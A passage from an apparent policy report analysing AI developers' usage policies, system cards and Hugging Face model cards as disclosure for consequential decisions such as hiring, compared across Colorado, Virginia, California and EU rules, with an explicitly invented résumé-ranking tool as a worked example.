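OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appears to offer an employer even less. Its first nine chapters cover subjects such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, false statements, alignment and health, the last of which could help a hospital. None has a heading on demographic bias, hiring or lending. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution was about misbehaviour by the model, but it applies equally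 to a hiring tool built on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has long sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### What the usage policy allows

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about consequential decisions than the system card. It lists eleven "High-risk Areas", including employment, credit, insurance, housing, education, health care and public benefits. Employment includes screening, ranking and rejecting candidates. Credit includes assessing creditworthiness for loan decisions, and housing includes ranking rental applications.

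Anthropic permits these uses on two conditions. First, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. Second, the customer must tell the people affected that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name Anthropic or the model. This disclosure would not be enough in Colorado, where the 2026 Act gives rejected applicants a way to find out the system's name, version and developer.

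Other uses are forbidden outright:

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure |
| Approving car loans with no human review | Not allowed, even though the decision favours the borrower |
| Paying an insurance claim in full with no human review | Allowed where the law permits |
| Summarising CVs for a recruiter who then decides | Probably exempt from both conditions |
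| Inferring an applicant's emotions from a video interview | Forbidden |
| Rating tenants' trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent | Forbidden |
| Recommending whether to grant a prisoner early release | Forbidden |

The largest gap is in the row on summaries. Anthropic exempts internal summarisation and analysis that is not itself the final recommendation. If a recruiter reads only Claude's summaries of 500 CVs, a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job may decide the outcome, yet the policy gives the applicant no right to know that AI was involved.

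Anthropic has changed its policy on these decisions more than once. An early version listed "automated determination of employment and housing decisions" alongside law enforcement uses, and Anthropic apparently intended to bar both. By 2025, it allowed employment uses with human oversight and disclosure, but required these only for outputs that consumers see, not for dealings between businesses. An employer could have argued that a ranking seen only by its recruiters was exempt. The current text, in force since 12 November 2026, rules out that argument because it covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation.

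OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 similarly barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit and insurance without human review.

These lists are evidence in the dispute over foreseeable uses. In 2024, the Consumer Technology Association argued that developers of general-purpose models could hardly determine every possible task. Without trying to do so, Anthropic has named the kinds of decision in which its model could seriously harm a person, which is roughly what Colorado's 2024 Act would have required of a developer. General-purpose developers can evidently foresee uses at this level of detail. The policy does not describe how well the model performs in each area. Anthropic warns only that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases", without saying which of the eleven areas it means.

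Anthropic writes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it drew on misuse it had observed over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. It asks users to report outputs that seem biased or inaccurate, so an employer's complaint could give it actual knowledge of a problem in hiring. The policy does not commit Anthropic to passing such a complaint on to other customers.

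Colorado's exclusion for chatbots gives developers a reason to ban consequential decisions outright, because a policy that allows them with human review probably does not qualify for the exclusion. A court might treat Anthropic's conditions for ranking applicants as evidence that the company had "documented" that use, which could expose it to a share of the fault. An unenforced ban would be legally safer for the developer, but it would help applicants less than a human review that takes place.

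### Who has to follow the policy, and who checks

The policy covers toolmakers, businesses that access Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of any product that includes Claude. Both the toolmaker and the employer are therefore "users" who must arrange the review, and the policy does not divide the work between them. The toolmaker may assume that the employer's recruiters will do the review, and the employer may assume that the tool already meets the model developer's rules. A careful toolmaker would settle who does what in its contract with the employer and explain to recruiters what to check.

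Anthropic monitors for violations of its usage policy and can warn a customer, limit its access or cut it off. Anthropic used to act if it "learned" of a violation, but under the new wording it may act if it suspects one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). This makes the rules easier to enforce, but an employer could lose its hiring tool partway through a recruitment round because of something the toolmaker did for another client.

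Monitoring is also a poor way to check for human review. Anthropic can see that a tool sends CVs and gets rankings back, but usually not whether a recruiter then spent ten minutes on each applicant or approved every ranking without reading it. The employer has that evidence, but the policy gives a rejected applicant no way to demand it.

### What California and the EU require

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report when they release a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use, its release date, the languages it supports, its types of output and a way to contact the developer. Developers can meet this requirement by including the information in a system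 card.

The law limits the first of these items to *intended* uses, as Colorado's 2026 Act does. A developer of a general-purpose model could probably comply with a phrase such as "writing, coding and analysis", which gives an employer no information about hiring. The item on restrictions is more useful because it puts rules such as Anthropic's conditions on ranking applicants in a public document that state law requires.

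Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The definition does not cover a model that unfairly rejects a million job applicants. The imbalance in the cards predates the law, since OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was already mainly a safety report, but the law gives developers no reason to correct it.

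The EU AI Act directs its documentation to toolmakers. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Annex XII sets the minimum:

- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the types of system into which a company can integrate it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
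- the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters, and the inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions for use
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it.

Annex XII does not mention error rates or bias. Annex XI includes the developer's methods for detecting biases in the data, but that information is for the authorities. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 13 will require the toolmaker to give employers the tool's expected accuracy, so the toolmaker receives less information than it needs to meet its own duties.

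Beyond the minimum list, the toolmaker can rely on one broader provision, which requires the documentation to give it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to comply with the Act. A toolmaker could argue that it cannot assess discrimination in its hiring tool without the model's bias results. The model's developer could answer that it may withhold trade secrets and that the toolmaker can test the finished product itself. Both have a point, but the developer's answer does not cover problems in the training data, which the toolmaker can observe only through their effects.

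The Model Documentation Form, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, turns these lists into fields and marks which are for toolmakers and which are for the authorities. Developers that sign the relevant chapter also agree to answer toolmakers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. These requests may be more useful than the form because a toolmaker can ask specifically about hiring. An employer cannot make these requests itself and has to persuade its toolmaker to ask. In a separate compliance framework, Anthropic describes how it meets both SB 53 and the EU code.

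Two bills pending in the US Congress would give such cards a role in federal law. H.R. 8094 would accept them as a form of disclosure. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products, but only if the developer publishes a model card and a specification of how the model should behave.

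### What federal agencies ask vendors for

A large buyer can demand documents even if no statute requires them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on how federal agencies should buy large language models. Under the memo, agencies should obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; resources for users; and a way for users to report problems. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement procedures.

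The memo carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI", so it is meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Anthropic's card includes a relevant test. The company tested Mythos 5.1 on 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, and another Claude model judged whether the responses treated both sides with similar depth and quality. Anthropic reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. An official at a benefits agency could use this figure to address the memo's main concern but would still have no evidence on whether the model treats disabled claimants fairly.

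A vendor can also meet the memo's minimum with a system card and no data card. The memo lets agencies ask for more detail on training and evaluations, and an agency that buys a model for eligibility decisions should do so.

### When a limit binds the buyer

M-26-04 lists the acceptable use policy among the documents that an agency should collect, which treats it as a source of information, but the policy also restricts what the buyer may do with the model. A system card stating that nobody had tested a model for selecting military targets would give officers important information and leave the decision to them, whereas a vendor that forbids this use by contract has already made the decision.

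The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about binding limits of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.

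The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

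A military that depends on a model can reasonably fear that the vendor could interfere with it during an operation, but a vendor that believes its model is too unreliable for a lethal task can reasonably want more than a warning, which the buyer can ignore. The ruling concerns national security procurement and does not decide whether a developer can, for example, hold a private employer to a ban on unreviewed hiring decisions. It also gives agencies no reason to refuse documentation, because a system card that describes a model's weaknesses gives the vendor no control over how the agency uses the model.

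Under its public policy, Anthropic may now agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. This makes the policy less informative. The standard text requires a qualified person to review a decision to cut someone's benefits, but a claimant cannot tell from it whether the agency has negotiated other terms. An agency could solve this, at least for civilian uses, by publishing the restrictions from its own contract.

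### Whether developers disclose more than they used to

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their AI models. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

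Part of this fall comes from the method. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and assessed a somewhat different group of companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. But IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. The weakest areas were training data, computing power, and the use and effects of models after release. The first and last matter directly to an employer, who wants to know what shaped how the model rates applicants and whether other employers have had trouble with it.

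A company can publish 200 pages of safety tests and still score poorly on data, because the index does not measure the length of a system card. The 2025 edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved disclosure. The law is unlikely to improve disclosure in the weakest areas, because it does not require developers to describe their training data or report how customers use their models.

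## What developers write when nobody prescribes the content

Large AI companies publish system cards that can run to hundreds of pages. Most developers write far less, and the best evidence of what they write comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models and datasets. Its model card template has headings for uses, risks and limitations, but developers can leave any section blank. In December 2025 the site held about 2.3 million models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found that about a third of them had no card.

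### How many cards describe a risk

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what developers write about risks. In July 2024 the researchers downloaded the records of 765,973 models on Hugging Face, of which 461,181 had a card. They used a program to search each card for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, and found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%.

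Most of these sections were empty. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template's request for risk information unchanged, and some others only referred readers to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all those on the site, named any risk.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, describes these cards more harshly. It reports that 96% of the cards with risk sections had copied them from an initial set of 2,672 cards. According to the catalog's figures, most of the identical sections were the unfilled template. Among the 9,668 cards that did name risks, roughly seven in ten still repeated another card's text.

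The catalog also uses an earlier collection of 32,111 cards from October 2022, which Liang and colleagues analysed in a 2024 study. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. The share that named an actual risk fell much more, from between 13% and 16%, depending on which of two totals in the catalog is correct, to 2%. The number of cards naming a risk roughly doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

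Studies of popular models give much higher figures:

- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related terms.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards for models of different types and sizes.
- *Learning From the Best* (2026) looked closely at 18 popular cards.
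- Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to convert the documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable inventories.

| Study | Cards or models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 cards, July 2024 | At least one named risk | 2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with some use | Technical limitations | 17% |
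| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 varied cards | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Explicit content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | Safety-related terms | 75% |

The shares differ partly because popular models have better cards and partly because the studies set different standards. A card can meet the standard in the last row by using a single term from a list, even if it gives no useful warning. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when it failed. Only 183 of the 500 cards contained a term related to harmful bias, the risk an employer or lender most needs to know about.

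### What happens to warnings when someone adapts a model

Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of other models, made for example by *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on new data. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these relationships among 1.86 million models. An adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of adapted models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues think come from fine-tuning software. Some developers may therefore have published a card without opening it, which would help explain the number of blank templates.

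Copying the original model's warnings is sometimes reasonable. DistilBERT is a smaller language model derived from BERT, and the two have similar gender and racial biases, so the same warning belongs on both cards. But if a company fine-tunes a language model on its clients' past hiring decisions, those decisions may add bias that the original card can't cover. If the company only copies the original warnings, it could omit the one that matters most to an employer.

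Restrictions on use also tend to disappear. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a model, or an adaptation of it, to include the licence. Yet Laufer and colleagues found that when developers of adapted models changed this licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard open-source licences that contain no such restrictions. The original terms may still be binding, but the next company to build on the model will probably not see them.

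Chae and colleagues found that only 21% of the 500 most downloaded models had a usage policy that their model card or licence mentioned. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but their cards and licences don't mention it. Chae and colleagues also note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users can reach only through a link they may not have noticed. If a developer doesn't tell a toolmaker that its policy bans using the model for hiring decisions, the toolmaker can hardly tell an employer.

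### Which harms developers name and which they miss

To build the catalog, Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o extract each risk as a short phrase from the 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections. Its results matched human judgements 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The extraction produced 3,588 risks, which two of the researchers reduced to 2,863 by removing similar entries by hand. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories and agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

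The researchers then compared developers' concerns with the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, which at the time contained 869 media-reported incidents in which AI systems had caused harm or failed. The table combines the two largest categories, discrimination and system failures. The researchers' figure for them is what remains after subtracting the other categories.

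| Type of harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content, and failures of the system itself | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Fraud, disinformation and other malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
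| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44%) and system failures (37%), which they can often observe in tests. Some of their warnings were precise, such as one about texts longer than 128 tokens (the pieces a language model divides text into), but others, such as "makes mistakes", would fit any product.

Malicious use is the largest gap. The card for one video generator listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, without explaining what someone might do with them. The incident database includes a case of scammers using deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

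This gap gives some support to the business associations' argument in Colorado that developers can't predict how other people will use their systems. Rao and colleagues also think harms of this kind are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. But fraud differs from consequential decisions, where the main legal risk is usually discrimination, the harm developers named most often. They commonly mentioned bias in hiring and health care. Some cards also warned against relying on the model alone for urgent medical decisions or using it in place of a lawyer. Developers who write about risks at all can evidently foresee these uses even when no law requires them to.

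The cards' failure to cover overreliance matters more for consequential decisions. A recruiter who accepts every ranking without reading the CVs is relying too much on the system. Colorado's 2026 Act requires developers to give instructions for human review, but judging by the cards, developers appear to have had little practice in writing about how such review fails.

The incident figures are a poor measure of how common each harm is. The database relies on the press, which is more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a tenant's rejection because of a score the tenant may never learn existed. The figures for developers measure what they publish, which is not necessarily what worries them. Duplicates also bias these figures. The comparison counts every mention in the cards, so a paragraph that appears on a thousand cards counts a thousand times.

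### Dataset cards and the effect of a form

Dataset cards have a similar gap. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first presented in 2023) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face and three other sites. The documentation described tasks the data had already been used for in 95 cases and recommended uses in 62. It named a use to avoid for only two datasets, and none of it analyzed how using the data might affect the people the data describes.

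According to *RiskRAG*, a larger 2024 study of Hugging Face dataset cards by Yang and colleagues also found that the cards contained little about appropriate use. The landlord who screens tenants with car-loan data would therefore probably learn what the data was good for, but not that it was unsuitable for his purpose.

Rondina and colleagues also found that the design of a site affected what people wrote. On two of the sites, all 25 sampled datasets described their licence and terms of use, compared with 12 of 25 on Hugging Face. The researchers think sites can encourage better documentation by including a field for each item, which supports prescribing the contents of a card.

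A field can also be filled in without containing anything useful, so checking only for empty fields would miss the problem. Erfan and colleagues found a description in nearly all of their 97,940 inventories, but only 211 of these descriptions, or 0.2%, were more than placeholder text. The conversion program may be partly to blame. It found no statement of intended use for any model, yet some developers do write them. *Learning From the Best* notes, for instance, that the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion has sections on intended use, misuse and out-of-scope use.

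### Whether better documentation changes decisions

Developers would have a commercial reason to write careful cards if users preferred well-documented models. Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. People choose models for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that nobody reads the cards, but it suggests that a thorough card won't bring a developer many more downloads.

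*RiskRAG* tested more directly whether better risk information helps people choose a model. RiskRAG is a program that drafts a risk report for a developer to edit. It works in four steps:

- It searches the 2,672 distinct cards and 649 incidents for those most similar to the new model's description.
- GPT-4o rewrites the risks it finds as short phrases and adapts them to the new model.
- The program suggests four likely uses of the model, matches each risk to a use, and adds ways to reduce the risk.
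- It gives priority to risks that affect several uses or have already caused a recorded incident.

Rao and colleagues first checked the program's drafts against 215 popular cards. When it drew on the ten most similar cards, the program found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it produced were on the original cards. They attribute the low overlap partly to gaps in the cards, and when they examined ten cards by hand, most of the additional risks were relevant. The program also made plain errors, such as listing misleading images as a risk of a model that couldn't create images.

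In the first user study, 50 AI developers had to write to their manager asking for approval to use a language model in hiring. The proposed product was a chatbot that either ranked applicants' assessments or helped filter their CVs. Each participant saw the risk sections of one model's original card and a RiskRAG report on another model, and rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. The RiskRAG reports scored higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08), and 74% of participants preferred them. But they did not score significantly higher for relevance to the hiring task (4.27 against 4.04). An employer needs risk information that is relevant to hiring, and risks borrowed from similar models may not provide it.

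The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for describing photographs or writing subtitles. They then read about a related incident and the risk information for both models, and could change their choice. Three of the researchers scored the participants' reasons. Developers and designers gave significantly better reasons after reading RiskRAG reports than after reading the original cards. The improvement for media professionals was not statistically significant.

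With RiskRAG, 82% of developers and 70% of designers changed their choice of model, compared with 76% and 62% with the original cards. The study can't show how much of this was due to the documents, because everyone also read about an incident. It also can't show that people made better choices, because the researchers deliberately picked models of similar quality. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading, but the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with the original cards.

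These results support giving people specific, organised information about risks. They don't show that an employer who receives such a report will buy a fairer hiring tool. To test that, researchers would have to follow real purchases and then measure how the tools treat applicants.

### What this means for a legal duty

Most of these cards are not written for customers. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked models by downloads and sampled every 100,000th one. The first had nearly 149 million downloads, and the next sampled model with a card had 102. A company that sells hiring tools has customers who ask questions and contracts that can require it to answer. It may give those customers private documents that are far better than a public card, but its lawyers may also advise it to write less. The finding that only 2% of cards name a risk is therefore not an estimate of how many commercial vendors would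 name one.

The cards are better evidence of how a duty to disclose known harms, such as the one in Colorado's 2026 Act, can fail. A toolmaker that has tested nothing could copy the known limitations of the language model it uses and truthfully add that it knows of no others. This could be worse for the employer than a blank template, which would at least show that information is missing.

A prescribed form would help if its questions required answers specific to the product, such as the version number, the date of the last test, or the number of older applicants in the test data. A developer can't honestly copy those answers from another product's documentation, as almost any developer can with a phrase like "may reflect biases in the training data". The federal card for hospital software included some questions that required specific answers.

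Regulators could also look for copied text, as the researchers did when they found identical sections among 64,116 cards. In the EU, outsiders will be able to do the same with the public database of instructions for use. Colorado's developers send their documents only to deployers, so an employer would struggle to discover that five competing vendors had supplied the same page of limitations. This search will work less well as developers use language models to write their cards, because a program such as RiskRAG rewords what it borrows. To find out whether a warning is based on a test, an inspector will have to ask for the test results.

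## One hiring tool documented under five rules

An invented example lets us compare the rules on the same facts. A company sells a program that ranks résumés and recommends applicants for interview. It trained the program on 120,000 past applications for warehouse jobs and the employers' decisions on them, and markets it for warehouse hiring. In the company's tests, the program recommended 300 of 1,000 warehouse applicants under 40 and 210 of 1,000 over 40. The company never tested it on applicants with disabilities. A hospital then buys a licence on standard terms and uses the program to hire nurses. The company knows the buyer is a hospital but has not asked which jobs the program is for.

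The hospital would want to know about the age result, the missing disability test, the program's unsuitability for nurses, and the make-up of the training data. Of the five rules compared here, only Colorado's 2026 Act (from January 2027) and the EU AI Act (from December 2027) will bind developers of hiring tools.

### The age gap and the four-fifths guideline

The program recommended 30% of the younger applicants and 21% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.70. Under the *four-fifths* guideline, which American employers have long used, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. To reach 0.80, the program would have had to recommend 240 older applicants instead of 210. If the program favoured neither group, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 such tests. The ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, though, because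 the older applicants may have had less of the experience the job required.

The guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Uniform Guidelines require employers to show that a method with an adverse impact is job-related, and they define selection procedures broadly enough to include AI screening tools (National Law Review, 2026).

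The federal government began to abandon the Guidelines in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel office removed references to them effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). On 8 December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2 to 1 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable under Title VII for selection methods that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The commission had said that rescission would not affect how other agencies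 apply the Guidelines, according to National Law Review.

The 0.80 guideline never officially applied to this example, because the Guidelines exclude age and disability discrimination, which other federal laws cover. Employers who use 0.80 for age do so only as a convenient benchmark. None of the five rules mentions the guideline, so its withdrawal does not release the company from disclosing the gap. The withdrawal may help the company argue that 0.70 is no cause for concern, because critics have one fewer official threshold to cite. The two rates are therefore more useful to the hospital than a statement that the program passed or failed.

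### What the company would have to tell the hospital

In the table, "probably" means that the answer depends on a reasonable but contestable reading, and "unclear" means that the text supports either answer. The answers for the industry proposal apply the limit stated by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which covers only known risks of intended and contracted uses. Some of these answers also depend on which documents would have stayed on the list that the associations wanted to shorten.

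| Rule | Age result | No disability test | Unsuitable for nurses | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act, § 6-1-1702 | Yes, as a risk: (2)(b)(II). Unclear whether with figures: (2)(d), (3)(a) | Probably: (2)(b)(II), (2)(c)(I) | Probably: (2)(b)(II), (2)(c)(V) | Yes, a summary: (2)(b)(I). Checks on sources: (2)(c)(II) |
| Industry proposal, amending § 6-1-1702 | Probably: limit stated at (1) | No, unless (2)(c)(I) stays | No, unless the contract covers nurses: limit stated at (1) | Only if (2)(b)(I) or (2)(c)(II) stays; no dataset cards under (3)(a) |
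| Virginia HB 2094, § 59.1-608, if it applies | Yes, as a risk: (B)(2)(a). Unclear whether with figures: (C) | Probably: (B)(2)(a), (B)(3)(i) | Unclear: (B)(1), (B)(2)(a), (B)(3)(iv) | Unclear: no specific item, only the catch-all in (B)(4) |
| Colorado 2026 Act, § 6-1-1702 | Yes, as a known risk: (1)(c). No express duty to give figures | Unclear: (1)(c) | Intended uses, yes: (1)(a). A warning, unclear: (1)(a), (1)(c) | Yes, categories: (1)(b). Unclear whether "warehouse" must appear |
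| EU AI Act, Article 13(3)(b) | Yes, as a risk: (iii). Accuracy by group "when appropriate": (v) | Probably: (iii) | Probably: (iii) | Relevant information "when appropriate": (vi) |

Each rule applies here only if it covers a hospital that uses the program to hire nurses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified a system by its use "when deployed", so the company's focus on warehouses would not have mattered. Colorado's 2026 Act exempts hospitals, but not for employment decisions. Because the company offered its program for hiring, the hospital has a stronger claim to the documents than a landlord who uses a car-loan score, though the company could still argue that it licensed the program only for warehouse jobs. In the EU, recruitment is a listed high-risk use.

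Virginia's bill might not have applied, because it defined "consumer" and "substantial factor" narrowly. It also excluded systems intended for a "preparatory task", which could describe a program that only suggests whom to interview. The associations wanted to add the same exclusion in Colorado. Virginia's bill also exempted hospitals that use AI for an "administrative" function, which might include hiring. The company is not a hospital, so it might still have had duties of its own, and the bill required courts to read exemptions narrowly.

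Where a rule applies, the age result is the easiest item to decide, because the company measured the gap itself, in the use it intended. The associations' draft would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of anti-discrimination law, so the company could argue that a test ratio is not a violation. But a developer can know of a risk before any court finds a violation.

Most of these rules would let the company disclose the risk without giving the two rates. It could write that the program "may recommend older applicants less often", and the hospital would not know whether the gap was one percentage point or nine. Virginia's bill offered the hospital a way to get the figures, because it required the company to share any relevant impact assessment it had completed, as far as feasible and necessary. The hospital might also have obtained them under Colorado's 2024 Act, because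 it needed performance metrics for its own assessment.

None of the rules expressly requires a developer to list the groups it has not tested, though the three that cover foreseeable risks come close. Someone who spent a year in medical treatment has a gap in their résumé, and a program trained on employers' past decisions may have learned to mark down applicants with gaps. A careful developer would expect this without a test, so the hospital would probably learn of the risk, but perhaps not that nobody had measured it. Under Colorado's 2026 Act, the developer's duty to disclose the missing test depends on whether a system's "known limitations" include gaps in the evidence about it. The company knows that it ran no disability test, but it could argue that this is a limitation of its research and not of the program.

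Under Colorado's 2024 Act, the company would probably have had to list nurse hiring as a foreseeable use. The hospital, like the landlord with the car-loan score, might have taken that listing as approval. The item on limitations should have prevented this misreading, because a developer can foresee that a program trained on warehouse applications will judge nurses badly.

Under the 2026 Act, the hospital gets a statement of intended uses. If the statement mentions only warehouse jobs, the hospital can infer that the tool wasn't intended for hiring nurses. The attorney general's draft rules would add little, because they would have developers list the *types* of consequential decision they intend the tool for, and hiring a nurse is the same type as hiring a warehouse worker.

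Under EU rules, developers must warn of foreseeable misuse only where it may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A program that rewards warehouse experience could put weaker nurses at the top of the list and so endanger patients. The company would reply that a hospital checks nurses' licences and interviews them before they treat anyone. Those checks reduce the danger, but the hospital never interviews the good nurses whom the program ranked low.

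FindLaw's text of the 2024 Act requires summaries of the "type of data" used for training, and the 2026 Act requires the categories of training data. The phrase "job applications and hiring decisions" arguably satisfies both without revealing that all the jobs were in warehouses. That omission would be hard to defend under Colorado's draft rule, which requires the description to give a "meaningful understanding" of the data. No rule expressly entitles the hospital to know how many of the 120,000 applicants were over 40, although in the EU the company's technical file should cover such matters for the authorities.

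### A vague use statement and a usable one

The company could describe its program like this:

> This product helps employers identify strong candidates. Like all AI systems, it may reflect biases in its training data. Customers should use it responsibly, with appropriate human oversight and in compliance with applicable law.

Every sentence in the statement is true, but the hospital can't act on any of them. The same statement could equally describe a program that marks job applicants' essays. It may also hurt the company, because "helps employers" covers hospitals as well as warehouses. In a discrimination case under Colorado's 2026 Act, a rejected nurse could quote the statement as evidence that the company had documented the program for hiring in general and should bear a share of the fault.

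A usable statement takes six lines:

> 1. Use version 2.3 to rank résumés for warehouse jobs. A recruiter must make the decision.
> 2. Do not use it for nursing or any other job. We have not tested it on other jobs.
> 3. We trained it on 120,000 applications for warehouse jobs and the employers' decisions on them.
> 4. In our tests, it recommended 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 210 of 1,000 over 40. We do not know why.
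> 5. We have not tested it on applicants with disabilities.
> 6. Have a recruiter read the résumés it ranks low. Compare its recommendations by age every three months and send us the results.

Line 1 lets the hospital see, before it pays, that the program is meant for other jobs. If it buys the program anyway to hire staff for its own storeroom, it can check that the version on the screen is the one the company tested. It can also give the version number to a rejected applicant in Colorado who asks for it.

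The hospital's lawyers can use line 2 to work out who would pay for a mistake. If the hospital uses the program for nurses against this instruction, the company has a strong argument that it bears no share of the fault under § 6-1-1707 of Colorado's 2026 Act. In the EU, the hospital would be breaking the instructions for use. It can avoid both problems by asking the company to test the program on nurses and name nursing in the contract, or by buying another product.

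Line 3 explains why the documentation prohibits using the program for nursing jobs, which makes people more likely to comply. Warehouse applications rarely mention nursing licences or ward experience, so the program had little chance to learn how much weight to give them. A manager who reads only "not for nursing" might suspect that the company's lawyers added it as a precaution.

The figures in line 4 let the hospital estimate the effect on its own applicants. Suppose 200 people under 40 and 200 people over 40 apply for storeroom jobs. At the tested rates, the program would recommend about 60 of the younger applicants and 42 of the older ones. The hospital can decide whether to accept a difference of 18 people, and recruiters can read the low-ranked résumés to see what the program undervalues. The hospital can't use these figures to predict what would happen with nurses.

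The hospital learns from line 5 of a gap in testing that it can't easily fill, because American employers generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before offering them a job. The company could run the test more easily, for example by giving the program pairs of résumés that are identical except that one shows a year away from work. Until the company does, the hospital can offer any applicant a review by a recruiter who has not seen the ranking.

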